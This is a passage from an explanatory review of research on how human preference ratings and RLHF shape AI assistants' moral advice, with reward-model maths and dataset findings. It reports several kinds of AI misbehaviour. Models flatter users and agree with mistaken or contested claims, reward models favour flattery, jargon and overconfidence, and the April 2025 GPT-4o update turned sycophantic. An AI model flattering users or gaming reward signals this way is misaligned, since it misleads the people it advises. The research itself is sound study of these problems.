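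None of these studies varied only how decisive the advice was. Cheng and colleagues changed which side the verdict took, and Krügel and colleagues removed the reasons for the verdict, but the verdict stayed firm in both studies. Howe and colleagues gave people a choice between answers that differed in balance, but those answers also differed in many other ways.

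## What the preference datasets reward

Developers train reward models on preference datasets, so these datasets show more directly than forum votes or experiments what an assistant might learn. Most of the evidence on decisive advice comes from five public datasets.

| Dataset | Who chooses | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | Two replies, of which they pick the more helpful |
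| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | Two replies to the same message, usually from different models |
| PRISM | Annotators from varied backgrounds | Replies from 21 models, often on controversial subjects |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Four replies that one model wrote to reflect diverse values |
| Reddit | Forum users | Pairs of comments from Stanford Human Preferences |

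Most of the conversations do not involve moral advice, and a preference for direct answers about travel or cooking might not extend to advice about a family quarrel.

### Earlier findings on confidence and agreement

Three earlier studies suggested that ratings can favour a reply for its style. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic reply, as do models trained on people's preferences. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) varied how assertive a model's replies were. Assertiveness affected how many factual errors people thought the replies contained, so raters may mistake it for accuracy. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that preference datasets were biased against text that expresses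 uncertainty.

Studies like these begin with a feature that researchers already suspect influences ratings, such as confidence, so they can miss other features that predict raters' choices just as well.

### Finding the features that predict a choice

Movva and colleagues learn the features from the data instead of choosing them in advance. They remove questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems. They then turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and subtract one reply's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct this difference from 32 features, with about four active in a typical pair. The team uses a language model to describe how the replies differ in five pairs where a feature is strong, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies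 the description to 300 new pairs, and the team drops any description that doesn't match the feature.

The team then tests whether each feature predicts the rater's choice between replies A and B:

Pr(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature reply A has than reply B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The team estimates α, β and γ from the data. If β is positive, raters tend to prefer the reply with more of the feature, even when both replies are the same length.

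The team converts the results into changes in win rate to make them easier to read. A change of −14 points means the reply with more of the feature wins roughly 43 comparisons in 100, and the other reply wins 57.

Annotators' written explanations for some of their Community Alignment choices provide a check on the features. About 60 per cent of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33 per cent for a random set of inactive ones. But on HH-RLHF the features recover only 30 per cent of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing, compared with 77 per cent on PRISM and 93 per cent on Chatbot Arena.

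The table lists the features most relevant to decisive and nuanced advice. The last column gives the share of pairs in which each feature was active.

| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
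| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | −21 | 22% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |

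### Hedging, evasion and taking sides

People in the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Reddit data tended to choose firm answers over hesitant ones, which seems to support the hypothesis. But some of the descriptions combine traits that a test of moral advice would need to separate. For example, "Expresses uncertainty or deflects" could cover a nuanced reply such as "Weigh only" as well as an evasive one, and raters might object only to the evasion. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these choices may learn to avoid all uncertainty instead of learning to give a helpful answer where possible.

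Another dataset they analysed, PKU-SafeRLHF, was built to study the safety of replies and comes closer to separating hedging from evasion. Replies that gave a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing gained 9 points. But replies that used tentative instead of assertive language gained 3, so there was no sign of a penalty for hedging alone. The 3-point gain may be due to chance, and people judging replies to dangerous requests may welcome caution that would irritate them in family advice.

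Reddit users rewarded definitive answers, but it is less clear that they wanted simple ones. Concise, direct advice gained 31 points, but a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote gained 29, while detailed explanations of several sentences lost 10. These results are hard to reconcile, perhaps because such short descriptions capture the features only roughly.

PRISM provides the clearest evidence against the hypothesis. Its annotators discussed subjects such as abortion and religion. Replies that asserted a definitive opinion lost 8 points, and replies that refused to express an opinion lost more. Movva and colleagues conclude that these annotators wanted the model to engage with the subject and present several viewpoints.

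PRISM's other features support only part of that conclusion. Replies with a neutral, formal tone gained 9 points, but replies that avoided personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone lost 8. Presenting both sides' arguments made no difference. The annotators seem to have disliked partisan and evasive replies without rewarding balance for its own sake.

Raters may also have been rejecting opinions they disagreed with. A definitive opinion on abortion will put off many people who hold the opposite view, even if they generally like definitive answers. Few raters have a settled view about a stranger's brother, so they might rate a firm verdict on him more highly.

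The feature closest to nuanced advice, from Community Alignment, is whether a reply makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances. Replies that did this fared about as well as replies that gave a definitive recommendation. One annotator liked a reply that named different levels of language skill for different jobs, and complained that a rival reply was "too strict".

These annotators preferred practical advice. Concrete, practical suggestions gained 36 points over replies that turned the question into an ethical, philosophical or social critique, and actionable steps gained 17 points over abstract advice about mindset. "Weigh, then call" and "Cut off" each include a concrete step for the woman, so a preference for practical advice wouldn't favour the harsher reply.

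### Confident tone and length

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, start from a list of 40 traits, such as being more confident or more verbose. An AI annotator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides which of two replies shows each trait more, or that the trait doesn't distinguish them. The team compares these decisions with people's choices to calculate what it calls the trait's strength:

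strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator picked one reply as showing more of the trait. Agreement is how often people chose that reply. Strength runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when people tend to choose the reply that shows more of the trait.

The replies differed in structured formatting in 7,082 of 10,000 Chatbot Arena pairs. People chose the more structured reply in about 62 per cent of those pairs, which gives formatting a strength of 0.17. When the replies differed in offensiveness, people chose the more offensive one about 87 per cent of the time, but only 70 pairs differed in this way, so offensiveness had a strength of just 0.005.

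| Trait in Chatbot Arena | Strength |
|---|---|
| More verbose | +0.16 |
| More factually correct | +0.11 |
| More confident statements | +0.10 |
| Admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

Chatbot Arena's visitors favoured confident statements about as much as they favoured factual accuracy, at least as the AI annotator judged it. But replies that the annotator considered more accurate also tended to be longer and more confident, and the strength measure doesn't control for length. Part of the apparent preference for confidence may therefore be a preference for length or accuracy.

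The figure for admitted uncertainty looks small partly because strength depends on how often the two replies differ on a trait. If one reply admitted more uncertainty in a fifth of the pairs, a strength of −0.05 would mean that people rejected that reply in five out of eight of those pairs.

The results for length count against the idea that raters want short verdicts. The same preference for longer replies appears in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs. Each pair has two ratings from experts, two from non-experts and one from the model GPT-4 Turbo. Many people supplied the human ratings, each rating only some of the pairs. Verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for the experts, 0.37 for the non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on simpler cues than experts do, and that AI annotators may rely on them even more. Confidence was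 not among the five traits on which these groups differed most, so the gap between experts and non-experts on confidence can't be much more than 0.06.

The team also reports that PRISM's annotators favour confidence, as Chatbot Arena's visitors do. Definitive opinions lost 8 points in the same dataset, which seems to conflict with this finding, but a reply can sound confident without taking a side. An annotator who chose "People disagree about when a life gains moral status" over "I lean towards thinking abortion is wrong" would favour a confident tone and reject a partisan opinion. The difference in method may also matter, since Movva and colleagues adjust for length.

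Confidence is also hard to measure. In a separate comparison of AI models, Findeis and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether each model's replies were more confident than GPT-4o's. Gemini Flash gave GPT-5.1 a strength of −0.12, meaning less confident than GPT-4o, while Claude gave it +0.44. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini Flash gave +0.57 and Claude gave +0.07.

People also found the judgement difficult. Two of the researchers labelled 101 Chatbot Arena pairs by hand, and they agreed on whether the replies differed in confidence only slightly more often than expected by chance. When both saw a difference, they picked the same reply as more confident 67 per cent of the time. A different annotator might therefore produce a figure quite different from the +0.10 for Chatbot Arena.

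### Ratings of personal advice

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) focus on advice and draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the image people want others to have of them. An assistant can protect an asker's face by affirming them, or by avoiding anything that feels like a correction or an order. The team put 3,027 open-ended advice questions to 11 models and compared the replies with answers written by people. GPT-4o labelled both sets, and its labels matched the majority view of three human experts at least 83 per cent of the time.

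| What the reply does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the asker's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Hedges or makes vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the asker's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

The models' advice was therefore much less direct than people's. When the team required a verdict, the models' answer often depended on who was asking. The team took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had sided with the poster and used GPT-4o to retell each one from the other person's point of view. In 48 per cent of cases, models told both people that they were not in the wrong.

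An earlier version of the paper, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), examines preference data for the same behaviour. It uses 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets, and two-thirds of the requests come from PRISM. The replies that raters preferred were more likely to validate the asker's feelings and to use indirect language, which includes hedging and making suggestions instead of giving commands.

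Raters leaned towards indirect wording, which goes against the hypothesis that they reward decisive advice. This result is the most relevant to how raters judge personal advice. "It might help to call him" would probably count as indirect, and "Call him this week" as direct.

The result is compatible with the penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF, because raters could like gentle suggestions and still dislike replies that make no suggestion. "It might help to call him" is hedged but still suggests what to do, while the HH-RLHF feature describes replies that express uncertainty or deflect instead of answering directly.

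The team also looked for indirect action, their term for suggesting ways of coping or thinking that don't materially change the asker's situation. In one example, someone felt that a partner was lying to them. A human adviser wrote "End it", while GPT-4o suggested open communication and professional help, which the team classed as indirect action. Preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly on this measure. The measure only roughly separates advice to leave from advice to repair the relationship, but the result gives no sign that raters favour leaving.

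All of these comparisons warrant caution. They don't control for length, and longer replies have more room for sympathy and hedges. One of the three datasets, UltraFeedback, contains ratings by GPT-4 instead of people, although it supplied only 99 of the requests. AI advice is also so often indirect that many pairs probably contain two indirect replies, which can't show which style raters prefer.

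### When raters reward agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), distinguishes agreement with a sound claim from agreement with a mistaken one, because some validation is deserved. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim. An AI grader judged how well founded each claim was, then scored each reply from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The grader matched human judgements about 92 per cent of the time on 398 test examples.

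The team's main measure is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, these were 35.5 and 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. In the rest, the two replies were equally agreeable. The table also shows the gaps for moral and interpersonal claims that were contested or invalid.

| Dataset | All claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
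|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters modestly prefer agreement. When one reply was more agreeable than the other, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose it about 59 per cent of the time, and raters in Community Alignment did so about 52 per cent of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters do not generally teach models to flatter, because much of this preference occurs where agreement is appropriate. They also describe the differences that ELEPHANT found between preferred and rejected replies as small.

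Chatbot Arena's moral claims are an exception. Its visitors favoured agreement most strongly when the user's claim was invalid, which is when an assistant should be most willing to disagree. The team reports any category with more than 100 comparisons, so this figure may rest on fairly few comparisons. With about 100, chance alone could move it by about 13 points in either direction.

In Chatbot Arena, the gap was larger in high-stakes conversations (16.3 points) than in low-stakes ones (7.8), but in HH-RLHF it was smaller (2.9 points, compared with 12.5). Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the rating task may explain some of the differences between datasets. Chatbot Arena's visitors may choose whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more explicitly about values.

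Raters preferred validation more strongly when the user seemed less open to disagreement. The woman who has half decided to cut off her brother may be such a user, which would make her more likely to prefer the "Cut off" reply if she rated the replies on Chatbot Arena.

A preference for agreement can also lead raters to reject decisive advice. On the grader's scale, a neutral reply falls halfway between challenge and validation. A rater who consistently rewarded agreement would therefore choose "Cut off" over "Weigh only", but "Weigh only" over "Call", which firmly tells the woman to do the opposite of what she has in mind.

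### Which parts of the hypothesis survive

The evidence is strongest that raters penalise replies that avoid the question. This holds in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, even though their raters and subjects differ. There is also some evidence that raters prefer a confident tone, but the size of that preference depends heavily on who judges confidence. Definitive verdicts did well on Reddit and badly in PRISM, so there is no general preference for them.

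These studies offer little evidence that raters want advice with fewer considerations. Raters tend to favour longer replies, and neither adding conditions nor presenting both sides noticeably lowered a reply's ratings. However, none of the studies counted considerations, and a long reply may give only one reason.

These results are only correlations, and they depend on which replies people had to choose from. The replies in Community Alignment come from a model prompted for diverse values, so they differ mainly in content. PRISM's replies differ more in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. None of the datasets systematically pairs replies that recommend the same thing and differ only in how many reasons they weigh.

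Evidence on whether raters favour leaving over repair is especially thin. In Community Alignment, replies that recommended open communication and a change of mindset gained 2 points over replies that recommended strict boundaries or distance. If anything, this suggests raters favour repair, but the difference is tiny, and the feature combines communication with mindset.

Another Community Alignment result seems to point the other way, because replies that did not emphasise community or social ties gained 20 points. This may be weak evidence of how much the annotators value relationships. Replies that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, and Movva and colleagues found that this was probably because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. One person had asked what to wear to a formal event, and the losing reply recommended renting or buying second-hand for the environment's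 sake. Social ties may often have been just as irrelevant. A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of them, even in advice about a brother.

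## How a small leaning in the ratings can grow in training

Most of the leanings in the preference datasets are small. On Reddit, for example, definitive answers beat less definitive ones of the same length about 54 times in 100. An assistant trained on such votes can develop a much stronger leaning, because the usual method pushes it towards whichever reply scores higher rather than towards giving each kind of reply as often as people chose it.

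### From votes to scores

Reward models usually learn their scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It connects the scores of two replies to the chance that a rater picks one over the other:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are replies to the same message, and P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater chooses A. The reward model gives the replies scores r(A) and r(B), and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the difference, r(A) − r(B), into that probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A scores 1 point higher, it is about 73 per cent.

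Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 5 to both would change nothing. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from a win rate. If a reply wins 54 per cent of the time, its score must be ln(0.54/0.46) = 0.16 higher than its rival's, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Developers then train the assistant to earn high scores, but with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

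average reward − β × D

D measures how far the assistant has moved. It is the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the replies the assistant now gives. The number β sets the price of moving, so a small β allows large changes. The best solution has a simple form:

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

Here y is any reply, exp(x) means e^x, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the result. So r(y) − β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) must be the same for every reply, and rearranging this gives the formula.

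Small gaps grow because they are divided by β inside the exponential. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.16 becomes 1.6, and exp(1.6) is about 5. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured reply over its rival by about five.

### A worked case

Suppose 30 per cent of the starting model's replies to a moral question are decisive and the rest nuanced. Raters choose the decisive reply 54 per cent of the time, so it scores 0.16 higher. With β = 0.1, the decisive replies get a weight of 0.30 × 4.97 = 1.49, and the nuanced replies stay at 0.70. The new share of decisive replies is 1.49 ÷ (1.49 + 0.70), or 68 per cent.

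The table shows the same calculation for other values of β. It also includes a case where raters lean the other way and choose the decisive reply 46 per cent of the time, roughly as PRISM's annotators did with definitive opinions.

| Penalty β | Share of decisive replies if raters choose them 54% of the time | Share if raters choose them 46% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% |
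| 1 | 33% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 2% |

An 8-point difference in how raters choose can thus determine whether the same procedure produces an assistant that nearly always gives a verdict or one that almost never does. Amplification makes the direction of the leaning matter more, but it is not evidence that ratings favour decisive advice.

These values of β are realistic. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1. In its example, 80 per cent of people prefer one reply and 20 per cent prefer another. If both replies start out equally likely, training with β = 0.1 makes the assistant give the majority's choice 99.9999 per cent of the time. With β = 1, it would give that reply 80 per cent of the time.

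Whether this growth is a fault depends on why raters disagree. If the 46 per cent who chose the nuanced reply did so because they have different values, training has nearly erased the preference of a large minority. If they were tired or careless, and would have chosen the decisive reply on a second reading, training has removed an error. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about HH-RLHF, where raters disagree 37 per cent of the time and much of the disagreement may be random. When disagreement is random, giving the majority extra weight reduces the effect of individual errors, as taking a vote does.

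### What the worked case leaves out

The calculation is based on three assumptions that are not true in practice: that replies differ in only one feature, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, and that training runs until it reaches the best solution.

Real replies also differ in other ways, which can cancel or reverse the effect. The 54 per cent on Reddit is the advantage of definitive answers at equal length, but an assistant's nuanced replies are often longer. Suppose the reward model scores them 0.25 points higher for their extra length. The decisive replies then score 0.09 lower overall, even though raters prefer them at equal length, and with β = 0.1 their share falls from 30 to about 15 per cent.

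Something similar may happen with agreement. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that took the poster's side were on average about 125 characters shorter than the others. A reward model that favoured longer replies would therefore slightly discourage siding with the poster, and one that favoured shorter replies would encourage it.

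The size of the scores matters as well as their order. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models could therefore rank every pair of replies identically and still produce different assistants. A test that only measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the reply people chose would not reveal the difference.

The starting model also limits what training can do. If only 1 per cent of its replies were decisive, the same leaning with β = 0.1 would raise the share to about 5 per cent. A kind of reply that the starting model never gives would stay at zero. Common replies may also have an advantage in the ratings themselves. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work which found that annotators tend to favour text that a language model already finds likely, even when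 the alternatives are equally correct. Stock advice such as "communication is key" could benefit in both ways.

The same paper warns that trained models don't always narrow to a few favoured outputs. Depending on the model and the data, their outputs can be more varied than the text they were meant to match. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as the method's target, not as forecasts for any particular assistant.

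### When a behaviour grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that drops the assumption of a single feature. They apply it to sycophancy, but it holds for any behaviour that one can measure in a reply. Let g(y) be that measurement, for example 1 if reply y is decisive and 0 if it isn't. For a given message, the change in the average of g after full training is:

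change in g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) ÷ E[exp(r/β)]

E is the average over the starting model's replies, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Shapira and colleagues use the inverse of this β, so in their formula a larger β means stronger training. The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether a behaviour becomes more or less common. It becomes more common if the starting model's replies that show it tend to have higher values of exp(r/β), whatever the reason for their high scores.

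This method gives the same answer for the worked case. The covariance is 0.30 × 0.70 × (4.97 − 1) = 0.83, and the average of exp(r/β) is 2.19. Dividing the covariance by this average gives 0.38, so the share of decisive replies rises from 30 to 68 per cent. A behaviour changes little if the starting model almost always or almost never shows it, because the product of the two shares, here 0.30 × 0.70, is then close to zero.

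For light training, meaning a large β, the condition is simpler. The behaviour grows if replies that show it score higher on average than replies that don't. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap back to the ratings. Only comparisons between a reply that shows the behaviour and one that lacks it can create the gap. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the gap has the same sign as the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over those comparisons, where P is the chance that the reply showing the behaviour wins.

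Decisive replies can win most comparisons and still become rarer in training. Suppose they win 54 per cent of the time in 95 of every 100 comparisons, but only 2 per cent of the time in the other five, where the verdict would put someone in danger. They still win 51 per cent of all comparisons, but the heavy losses in those five pull their average reward advantage over nuanced replies just below zero, so very light training would make them slightly rarer. Stronger training, with β = 0.1, would all but eliminate the dangerous verdicts but increase the harmless ones until 67 per cent of replies were decisive.

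To test how often the condition for sycophancy holds, the team added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The replies that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

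They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the theory requires, choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on questions where agreement scored higher and less common on the others.

The effect of decisiveness on scores could vary in the same way. A reward model might score firm advice higher when a user describes a violent partner, and balanced advice higher when a user's brother has missed a birthday. Training would then make the assistant firmer in the first case and more balanced in the second, which would probably be an improvement.

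Several conditions must hold before we can conclude from the result that training makes moral advice too decisive. Someone has to label replies as decisive or not, reliably and separately from their length and tone. The starting model has to give both kinds of reply to the same message. Of those replies, the decisive ones must score higher. The preference datasets don't measure this, because many of their pairs come from other models with different habits. Training must also come close to the best solution. Nobody seems to have measured these things for moral advice.

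Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy grows more when the person who writes a message also rates the replies, because raters who share the user's mistake will favour replies that repeat it. The woman who has half decided to cut off her brother would be such a rater. A stranger who disagreed with her would have less reason to prefer "Cut off".

### Cancelling the growth

Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from growing. During training, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief:

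λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among the starting model's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average among its other replies. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. This penalty produces the assistant closest to what ordinary training would have given, among all those no more sycophantic than the starting model. In the worked case, an equivalent penalty on decisive replies would be 0.1 × ln(4.97) = 0.16, which equals the advantage the raters gave them, so their share would stay at 30 per cent.

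The idea is harder to apply to decisive advice than to sycophancy about facts, because the penalty applies only where the user's belief is false, and there is no agreed list of moral questions on which a verdict is wrong. Penalising every verdict would discourage telling someone to leave a dangerous home. There is also no reason to think the starting model's 30 per cent was the right amount.

Penalizing one feature can also increase another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty for length, and its average reply shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). Its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The team suggests that cutting length discourages hedging,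 which reward models tend to score as a lack of confidence. A developer who penalized length to make advice less rambling could therefore also make it more overconfident.

### Leanings that the reward model adds

A reward model imperfectly reproduces the preferences of the people who rated the replies. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2024) reports that an open reward model trained on HH-RLHF gave a higher score to the reply people had rejected in 26 per cent of pairs. Some of these mismatches probably reflect careless ratings, because GPT-4 often disagreed with the human choice on the same pairs. But a reward model can also exaggerate its raters' leanings or have leanings they don't share.

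*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early example involving stated confidence. The researchers took replies from a standard test for reward models and compared two copies of each, one stating a confidence of 7 or more on a scale of 0 to 10 and the other 3 or less. The reward models clearly favoured the more confident copy, whether the reply was good or bad. Assistants also stated higher confidence after training on human preferences than before. When the researchers retrained a reward model to favour high confidence only in good replies, the confidence stated by the resulting assistant matched its accuracy more closely.

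Newer models still have this problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them among the best available. They compared the scores for the same answer when it began "The answer is…" and when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". A wrong answer should score higher when hedged, because it is less misleading, but all five models tended to favour the direct version. When the team hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

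Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by removing the pattern of internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones. The same technique did not work well for sycophancy, because removing the tendency to agree with users' mistakes also reduced agreement when users were right.

These experiments used questions with correct answers, and the hedge expressed the speaker's own uncertainty. People also rate advisers lower for that kind of uncertainty, as Gaertig and Simmons found with forecasts. The experiments suggest that a reward model would score "I'm not sure, but I'd call him" lower than "Call him", even though the advice is the same. They don't show how it would score "A call is more likely to help than silence", which states the uncertainty as part of the advice.

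Reward models can also exaggerate a slight human leaning before the assistant's training begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of replies from a dataset that developers had used to train several reward models. When only one reply in a pair used technical jargon, people had chosen that reply 54.4 per cent of the time, almost the same leaning as in the worked case. The researchers then rewrote replies to add jargon, changing as little else as possible, and had people and four of the reward models compare the versions. The reward models favoured jargon far more than people did, and their choices differed from those of the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

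Vague replies had a similar advantage. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared replies that made a few specific claims with replies that made many general ones, mostly on questions about language research. The reward models favoured the vague replies much more than people did, which is evidence that they don't simply favour decisive advice. "Strong families are built on trust, respect and honest communication" contains no hedge and no verdict, and it wouldn't help the woman decide whether to phone her brother. A reward model that gives low scores to admissions of doubt but high scores to generalities could rate that sentence above both "Call" and "Weigh only".

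Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, help explain where such leanings come from. They trained the same small reward model on 25 different samples of PRISM, and did the same with Community Alignment. Each pair of replies was missing from some of the samples, so they could compare how well the model predicted the same choice with and without having been trained on it.

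The models seemed to memorise the wrong things. They used much of their capacity to memorise pairs in which raters had strongly preferred one reply, which did little to help them with new pairs. It would have been better to learn general rules from these easy pairs and memorise the difficult exceptions. The models also memorised incidental details of how researchers had built the datasets, such as which AI model had written a reply.

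On new pairs, the reward models relied on simple rules. They favoured longer and more complex replies, and replies that did what the user asked. They predicted the choice poorly when the reply people preferred was very short or refused the request, unless they had seen that pair in training.

The rule about length would count against "Cut off", which is 15 words long. The rule about doing what the user asks could help it, because it answers the woman's question about whether to stop speaking to her brother. "Weigh, then call" would do well under both rules. The models also showed little sign of a built-in preference for flattery. They were worse at predicting the winning reply when only that reply had accepted the user's framing without question.

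Verhoeven and colleagues mainly used a model with about a billion parameters, far smaller than commercial models, although a shorter run with a larger one led to the same conclusions. They measured associations, so they can't say that length caused high scores. Still, a reward model can learn little about scoring advice on family quarrels from a dataset that contains few of them. Its scores may then depend more on length and form than on what raters think of estrangement.

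### When an AI model is the judge

AI models that rate replies in place of people often follow a rubric, a set of written criteria, which can add its own biases. The models may also start out more biased towards flattery than people are. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote replies to flatter the user, people chose the flattering version about half the time, while three commercial AI models chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

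Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how rubrics can affect training. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed especially likely to lead an AI judge to reward agreement. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each value. Some of the rubrics rewarded sycophancy anyway. The one for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

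For each value, the team trained one copy of a small model with a rubric emphasising the value and another with a rubric emphasising its opposite. They measured how often each copy agreed with claims it should have challenged. The rate averaged 39.88 per cent for copies trained to emphasise the values and 36.93 per cent for those trained to emphasise their opposites, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The rate for a model trained with a neutral rubric was 37.89 per cent. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

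The average difference grew as training went on, as the theory of amplification would lead one to expect.

| Training steps | Difference in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

The gap had not levelled off when the experiment ended, so longer training might have widened it further. But the team had searched for values that would produce this effect, and with 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that training on a well-meant rubric can make a model agree too readily, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

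It also provides little evidence on whether rubrics make advice more decisive. A judge that rewards validation might score "Cut off" higher because the woman is already inclined that way. But the rubric for another value, user-centricity, rewarded replies that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". A judge using that rubric might score "Weigh only" higher because it leaves the decision to her, and would probably mark down "Call", which overrules her in its first three words.

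### Thumbs-up clicks and the GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of user ratings going wrong in a product. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and popular with users. The company believes that the update's changes, including a new signal based on users' clicks, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

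A small change in weights can have this effect because the signals are added together before the formula magnifies the total. Suppose flattering replies score 0.10 lower than honest ones on the main signal and 0.16 higher on users' clicks. If clicks get half weight, the total difference is −0.02, and training with β = 0.1 reduces flattering replies from 30 to 26 per cent. If clicks get full weight, the difference is +0.06, and flattering replies rise to 44 per cent instead. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones, but they show how a signal that seems useful at a low weight could reverse the direction of training at a higher one.

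OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. It did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up clicks, among other things, so this one probably had the same weakness as the training. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but none of the checks measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

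OpenAI first described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a fuller account a few days later, it added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year before, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

The update shows that approval from users can help push an assistant in a direction its makers did not want, even when other signals work against it. It is weaker evidence about decisive advice. Urging people to act on impulse resembles "Cut off", but the model's other faults, such as fuelling anger, need not involve a verdict. In its account, OpenAI does not say how often the model told people what to do before and after the update, and it says users' stored memories may also have contributed in some conversations.

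## What assistants advise, and whether ratings are the cause

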